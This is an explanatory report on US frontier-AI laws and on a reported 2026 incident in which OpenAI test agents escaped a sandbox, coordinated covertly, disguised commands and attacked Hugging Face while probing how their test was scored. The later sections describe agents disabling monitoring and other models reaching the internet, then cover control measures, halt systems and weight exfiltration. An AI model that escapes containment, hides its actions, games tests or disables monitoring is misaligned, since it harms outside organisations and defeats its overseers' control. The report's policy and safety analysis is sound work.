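SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

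A company must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

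The first three definitions require harm to have already occurred. If a thief copies the weights of a dangerous model and does nothing with them for a month, the company has no incident to report under the first definition, even though the theft may have made the model impossible to contain.

The company must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public does not see these reports, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

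SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

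*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this protection. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem must now rely on California's general whistleblower law.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they fail to. SB 53 does not authorise an injunction against a release, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

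### New York's RAISE Act before and after

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a bill much like SB 1047. Its sponsor, State Senator Gounardes (2025), compared using powerful AI without safeguards to putting a child in a car with no seatbelt or airbags.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost was more than $5 million. This would have closed one loophole, but some distillation costs far less.

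Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, reporting for the privacy association IAPP, also attributed the amendments to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

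The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not ban dangerous models. It copies most of SB 53, including the definition of a critical safety incident, but gives companies only 72 hours to report one. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, that can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

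A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

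| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or large fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
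| Ban on models posing unreasonable risk | Release and most internal use | None | Release and most internal use | None |
| Required shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for critical risks | None | None |
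| Injunction against a dangerous model | Yes | None in the act | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first alleged breach of the law. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" level but that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

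OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It does not appear to have announced an investigation or a penalty over the complaint since then.

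The dispute exposes a weakness in holding companies to rules they write themselves, because violations are harder to catch when the rules are vague. SB 1047 would have required companies to state their rules objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance easily. SB 53 has no such requirement, and it lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called SB 53's floor "low", since a company basically has to choose a safety plan and be honest about it.

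### What disclosure can and cannot do

Suppose Corvane, the invented company that planned to publish its model's weights in 21 days, is a large developer in California. Under SB 53, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of the release. If the summary is honest and Corvane's framework allows the release, the company complies with SB 53 even though its model can break into power stations. If the framework forbids the release and Corvane publishes the weights anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Other people would already have the weights by then.

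Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop the release. But Corvane could have waited up to 30 days after the release to submit its risk assessment, so the attorney general would probably have needed a whistleblower or an incident report to know in time that there was a reason to sue.

The best argument for disclosure is that published frameworks let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its stated standards, as the Midas Project did, and that reports on internal use may help officials learn which risks are worth regulating. The rules against false statements also make it risky for a company to exaggerate its precautions. A state that only collects information has less power to punish a company for political reasons than the Commerce Department had in June.

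So far, there is little evidence that disclosure leads to enforcement. SB 53 has produced one prominent complaint in eleven months and no announced penalty. Even if disclosure does help, a state need not drop the ban, since SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act combined the two. Hochul's complaint about vagueness is a better reason to drop it, because companies and judges could easily disagree about whether a risk is "unreasonable". A narrower option would be to let the attorney general seek an injunction when a company is about to break its own framework. This would not require a new safety standard, but it would give companies even more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

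### Changes since July 2026

In late August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models that bypass a company's internal security.

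The first proposal closely matches what OpenAI's agents had just done to Hugging Face. It would not cover a model that tried to copy its own weights without touching anyone else's data. A duty to monitor also does not by itself require a company to tell the state what it finds. Some news reports called the request a reversal, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* pointed out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom had asked for harmonised rules without mentioning SB 53.

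On September 9, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry could not be expected "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws set standards for auditors and require the state to create a register of them by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing. SB 53 still does not require companies to hire an auditor.

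Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Restoring SB 1047's ban and penalties would require a new statute.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and its developers each year and recommend whether to update them. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which the July intrusion called into question.

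### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, a rule called preemption. Congress has not passed a law that overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. President Trump has tried to restrain the states by other means, starting with Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

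The Justice Department created the task force in January, but other parts of the plan, including the Commerce Department's list of burdensome state laws, had stalled by May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March the White House asked Congress to act, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate development.

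In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to do this. Courts have not settled the matter. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

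The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which followed the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and its proposed three-year freeze on state regulation of AI development. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Under that wording, a state might have more freedom to ban dangerous models than to require reports about them, although courts could read the three areas broadly.

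*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel at which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for a single national standard, warning that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, plans to reintroduce a bill in Utah on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. He objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year limit on the states, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks SB 53 and the RAISE Act address.

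The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would also expand incident reporting. Someone would have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, a state sets a shorter reporting deadline than the federal one but a lower fine.

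## The OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face, and California's lawsuit

Most of the duties in the California and New York laws take effect around the time a company releases a model. In July 2026 the danger arose before release, during an internal test at OpenAI. Several hundred AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. California sued OpenAI in November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the attacks.

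### The July intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that had not been released. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the open internet.

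The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on July 8, and that flaws in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned work to others.

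On July 11 the agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. State officials later wrote that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but the METR investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's software scored the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and some joined in after noting that the attack was outside their task. The loss of control was local and ended within days.

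Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI has said it learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A letter from 15 state attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites a Reuters report whose sources said OpenAI did not notice for about a week. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, ten days after the attack began.

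The METR inquiry had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators said they had noted any important removals. They also had to rely on AI systems, which often made mistakes, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command it ran. The disguises were minor, but a regulator or court investigating such an incident would have to rely largely on the company's records, which agents may have altered.

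### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The intrusion caused none of the deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage that trigger most reports under SB 53. A week later, though, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

A model deceiving its developer is the only category of reportable incident that requires no harm, and it excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. KQED reported that this exception covers OpenAI's evaluation, but that is debatable, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking and some agents went beyond that by disguising their commands. Still, the state said the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, so OpenAI had little reason to fear a penalty for not reporting it. A spokesperson said the company had nevertheless contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

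California requires companies to disclose when hackers steal their customers' data, but it has no similar rule for a company whose AI does the hacking. The law therefore put more pressure on Hugging Face to disclose the break-in than on OpenAI.

A ban on releasing dangerous models would not have prevented the attack either, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own research computers and the more capable model was not on sale. SB 1047's ban also covered internal use but made an exception for testing, and the shutdown capability the bill required would not have helped until somebody noticed the attack. A company that cannot release a model may also test it for longer, which gives its agents more chances to escape.

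### Letters and subpoenas

No AI law clearly covered the intrusion, so state officials turned to older laws. The 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to Sam Altman on August 3. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, including notes about escaping OpenAI's constraints that an agent had apparently left for later versions of itself. They also asked the company to protect employees who reported problems, and to stop all tests that prompt models to carry out complex attacks until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

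OpenAI could legally have ignored the request to stop testing, because the letter was not a court order. But a court might have penalised it in a later lawsuit for destroying the records. On August 21 Alabama announced an investigation and a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) said the state was investigating whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's consumer protection laws.

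California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, had opened his own investigation by early September. He already had some authority over OpenAI because he had helped clear its restructuring in 2025. In return, OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

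Bonta served a subpoena on September 30. The state later alleged that OpenAI had responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

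On November 16, 128 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, Bonta filed the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleged that OpenAI agents had also got into databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases with health information, and had gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI.

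OpenAI itself reported the 80 losses of control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief episodes that never affected anyone else. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has not published a full list.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

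Pusateri is right that other companies have the problem, since Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins. In April, an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then got onto the wider internet on its own. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But if every laboratory knew that agents could escape, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable.

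### What the state has to prove

The first of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can win by proving any one of the three.

To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that OpenAI was likely to mislead the public, but not that anybody lost money. OpenAI had said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Its published safety framework also called for continuous monitoring, which the state alleges it never put in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. This is probably the state's strongest argument, because a judge would only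 have to compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. The argument would be weak against a company that had promised nothing, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework.

To prove an unlawful practice, the state must show that OpenAI broke some other law. It claims that OpenAI allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But laws against hacking generally punish people who knowingly break in, and the state itself says OpenAI lost control of the agents. The state therefore stresses OpenAI's choices. In the complaint, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and missed earlier signs that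 agents were getting out.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that lets the state act against conduct, such as polluting a river, that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

OpenAI could reply that its agents attacked only a few organisations, which are not a community, and that the public benefits from tests of dangerous abilities. The state would answer that it objects to running the test in a poorly contained environment. It also argues that future escapes could affect almost anything connected to the internet. A judge would have to decide whether a risk to everyone counts as a harm to a considerable number of people before most of them have been harmed.

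If the judge accepts that argument, public nuisance could be a useful safety tool. It can apply to technology the legislature did not foresee, and the usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the source of the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court applied the doctrine to three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million. But the lead paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI can say that it has already stopped the July test and fixed the environment.

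Public nuisance doctrine is also vague. It does not specify how much isolation is enough, so a judge without technical staff has to decide after something has gone wrong. In June, the Florida Attorney General asked a court to abate a public nuisance allegedly caused by ChatGPT, which the state says has harmed children and adults. If the same doctrine covers both teenagers' attachment to a chatbot and hacking by escaped agents, engineers can learn little from it about what to build.

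Both claims rely partly on OpenAI's own safety research, and citing it in a lawsuit may discourage companies from publishing such work. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later study in which the company found more capable models harder to supervise. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. So far OpenAI has moved towards more disclosure, promising in September to publish incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. But a company that expects its findings to be cited in a complaint may investigate less thoroughly. Lower penalties for self-reported failures would reduce this problem.

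### What California could win

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 reported losses of control counts as one violation, each defendant would owe

80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

or $400,000 for the two together. That is too little to affect decisions at a company of OpenAI's size. SB 53 allows larger fines but no injunction, which may be why Bonta relied on older laws.

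The total could be much higher if the court counted violations differently. The agents took roughly 17,600 separate actions in the attack on Hugging Face, and a $2,500 penalty for each would total $44 million per defendant. A court could also count misleading statements to customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

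The state also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits it gained through the alleged misconduct. Disgorgement could be worth far more than the penalties, but the amount is hard to calculate. The unreleased model earned nothing from customers during testing. The state could claim the revenue from customers who trusted OpenAI's safety promises, if it could show who they were.

The injunction matters most for containment. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the lawsuit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. An enforceable order would have to be specific. It could forbid any connection between hacking tests and the internet, require monitoring that agents cannot switch off, put named employees in charge of stopping a test, and give an outside expert access to check compliance.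 A judge could also forbid hacking tests until the expert had approved the environment.

An injunction also has to be backed by penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company that intentionally disobeys an injunction can owe up to $6,000 a day for each violation, or about $2.2 million a year. OpenAI could easily afford that, but its managers would also risk being held in contempt of court, and few large companies openly defy a judge.

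The parties may settle before trial. Bonta's office sued Hyundai and Kia under the same law for selling cars that were easy to steal, and in December 2025 it announced a settlement in which the companies agreed to install a free security update. A similar deal with OpenAI could bring changes sooner than a judgment would.

Courts can also act quickly when asked. A woman suing OpenAI in the same court applied for an emergency order on April 10, 2026, and had a hearing scheduled for April 13, according to *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). California could seek a temporary order too, but it waited four months to sue, so it would have trouble showing that it cannot wait for a trial.

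An injunction would cover OpenAI's internal use of its models but would not bind OpenAI's competitors. A few days earlier, four nonprofits filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes several other incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, the nonprofits want the companies to suspend further AI development.

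A judge would probably be more willing to make one company secure its tests than to halt a whole industry. A halt could also cost California a lot of money. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

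### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

By the time California sued, OpenAI had taken some of the steps a court might order. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the second pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI announced this pause on September 25, five days after it began.

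No court or regulator had ordered either pause. But several states were already investigating, so OpenAI may have acted partly to avoid stricter measures.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It has built a central system that can stop any job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

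The July attack gives a rough idea of how much the halt system would help. The agents took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds on average, so they would have taken about three more during a 35-second halt. A halt order on the first day would have ended the attack almost at once, but nobody at OpenAI gave one because nobody there knew about the attack. Cutting the halt time from 35 seconds to five would help far less than noticing an attack a day earlier.

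Noticing dangerous behavior may be the harder problem. A company cannot assume its monitoring will work, because some agents were able to disable it, though these were not the agents in the July test. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Isolation can also fail, as it did in July, when OpenAI thought its test environment was isolated.

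OpenAI can also drop these measures at any time. According to the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. A company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals, and OpenAI's second pause lasted only 11 days. In July, before either pause, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI compared OpenAI with a lettuce producer that had stopped sales indefinitely while federal officials investigated a disease outbreak. When OpenAI later paused, it decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

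### Rules for internal use

A law could require most of what OpenAI has done. Isolation and halt times are relatively easy to regulate, because an inspector can check the network and time a drill. It is much harder to judge whether a model poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have required. A fixed 35-second limit might become too long as agents get faster, so a regulator would need the power to change it.

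The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed to California would need a matching reporting duty. A simple version would make companies report every case in which an agent gets into an outside computer without permission, even if no one is hurt. With the 72-hour deadline that New York has adopted for other incidents, California would have had a report in July, within three days of OpenAI discovering its role. The state might receive many reports, since the nonprofits say that companies were investigating thousands of attacks and similar events, but even a one-line report of each would have shown officials how common they were.

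METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents and establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. They would also check whether the company's planned fix would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. METR needed OpenAI's invitation in July, but a law could give investigators a right to the records. That right would matter most when a company refuses to cooperate, as California says OpenAI did.

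The 15 attorneys general went further and asked OpenAI to stop its hacking tests until it could show that the tests were safe. A law like this would in effect require a licence for dangerous tests, which a company could get only by proving them safe. But companies and governments need such tests to find out what a model can do. If OpenAI stopped testing but kept using the model for other work, it would still be exposed to the danger but know less about it. A better rule would allow the tests only in facilities that meet an isolation standard, much as governments restrict work on dangerous germs to secure laboratories.

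A binding rule, unlike the monitoring promises in the White House accord, would need inspectors who can find out what companies are running, since a company that hides a test will not report an escape from it. The rule would also have to protect the model's weights, because OpenAI's halt system stops jobs only on OpenAI's own computers and could not stop a copy that an agent or a thief had moved elsewhere.

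## Model weights that have already spread

Anthropic could obey the order against Fable 5 within hours because every customer's prompt went to computers it controlled. But users who have downloaded the weights of an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer or even connecting to the internet. If a government orders the developer to withdraw the model, the developer can delete the download page, but existing copies keep working.

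To recall a model completely, officials would have to find everyone who has the weights and get each of them to delete the files. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them comply, ten people still have copies, and any of them can upload the model again. Meta had this problem in 2023 with LLaMA, a model whose weights it had given only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta got some websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the files directly between computers.

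### Release, theft and self-copying

When weights leave a company's control, the company has usually published them, which is legal in most cases. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which makes GLM.

Theft is harder to see. A thief may prefer to keep a stolen model secret, so officials might not learn that a copy exists. Moving the files is not much of an obstacle. A model with 2 trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take

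(8 × 10^12 bits) / (10^10 bits per second) = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that store the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, and its security staff have some time to notice. A government can require such limits in advance. Afterwards, it can prosecute the thief only if it can identify and reach them.

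A model could also copy itself. To do so, it would have to read its own weights, get them out of the company's network and find computers powerful enough to run them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had not copied themselves, so OpenAI could still have stopped them by shutting down the test. An agent built on an open-weight model can skip the first two steps by downloading its weights from a public website.

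### Spreading abilities without the weights

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, spreads the original model's abilities even if its weights never leave the company. A rival may query the original tens of thousands of times, according to MeriTalk. The rival's new model has different weights and a different owner, so an order against the original has no effect on it. Shutting down the original only stops the rival from collecting more answers.

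The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote in a joint report on November 20 that major Chinese developers had harvested answers from American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from. According to the Homeland Security Committee, the White House's science director had said in July that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for this purpose. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation.

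It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese models. If it matters a lot, they should fall further behind as American companies get better at blocking it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap, then three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. But the United States had also tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, so a wider gap would not show which measure had worked.

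### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The research group Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. This standard was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if its true score might plausibly be as high. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

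Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index and measured an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

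Open models seem to lag somewhat more in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two in mid-2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Measurement | Ability | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
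|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 3, 2026 | About 3 months (6 for the best American model) |

These figures may be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones. Closed laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. When progress is fast, a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Tom's Hardware notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on one widely used index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

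### What blocking one model achieves

Suppose a company is about to launch a hosted model that can break into hospital networks, and the government blocks the launch on January 1. If downloadable models lag hosted ones by six months, anyone can download a model with the same ability around July 1, so the order keeps that ability from the public for about six months.

The delay is shorter if officials act late or a competitor gets there first. Let *L* be the lag, *r* the time until a rival offers the same ability in a hosted model that nobody blocks, and *d* the time officials take to act after a launch. The ability then stays off the market for

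min(*L*, *r*) − *d*.

With a six-month lag and no rival, officials who take two months to act gain four months. If they act on the first day but a rival launches after three months, they gain three months. But blocking a model before launch could lengthen the lag, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query.

In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro has a higher score than any closed model released before Claude Fable 5.1 in September, including Fable 5. So even if Commerce had never lifted its June 12 order, by November 4, less than five months later, anyone could have downloaded a model with a higher general score than Fable 5. This comparison is rough, and it is weak evidence about hacking ability, which was Commerce's concern. But according to the House report, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about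 as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

AISI describes the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good open ones. They may also need to deliver the fixes faster. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

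### Chinese models inside American companies

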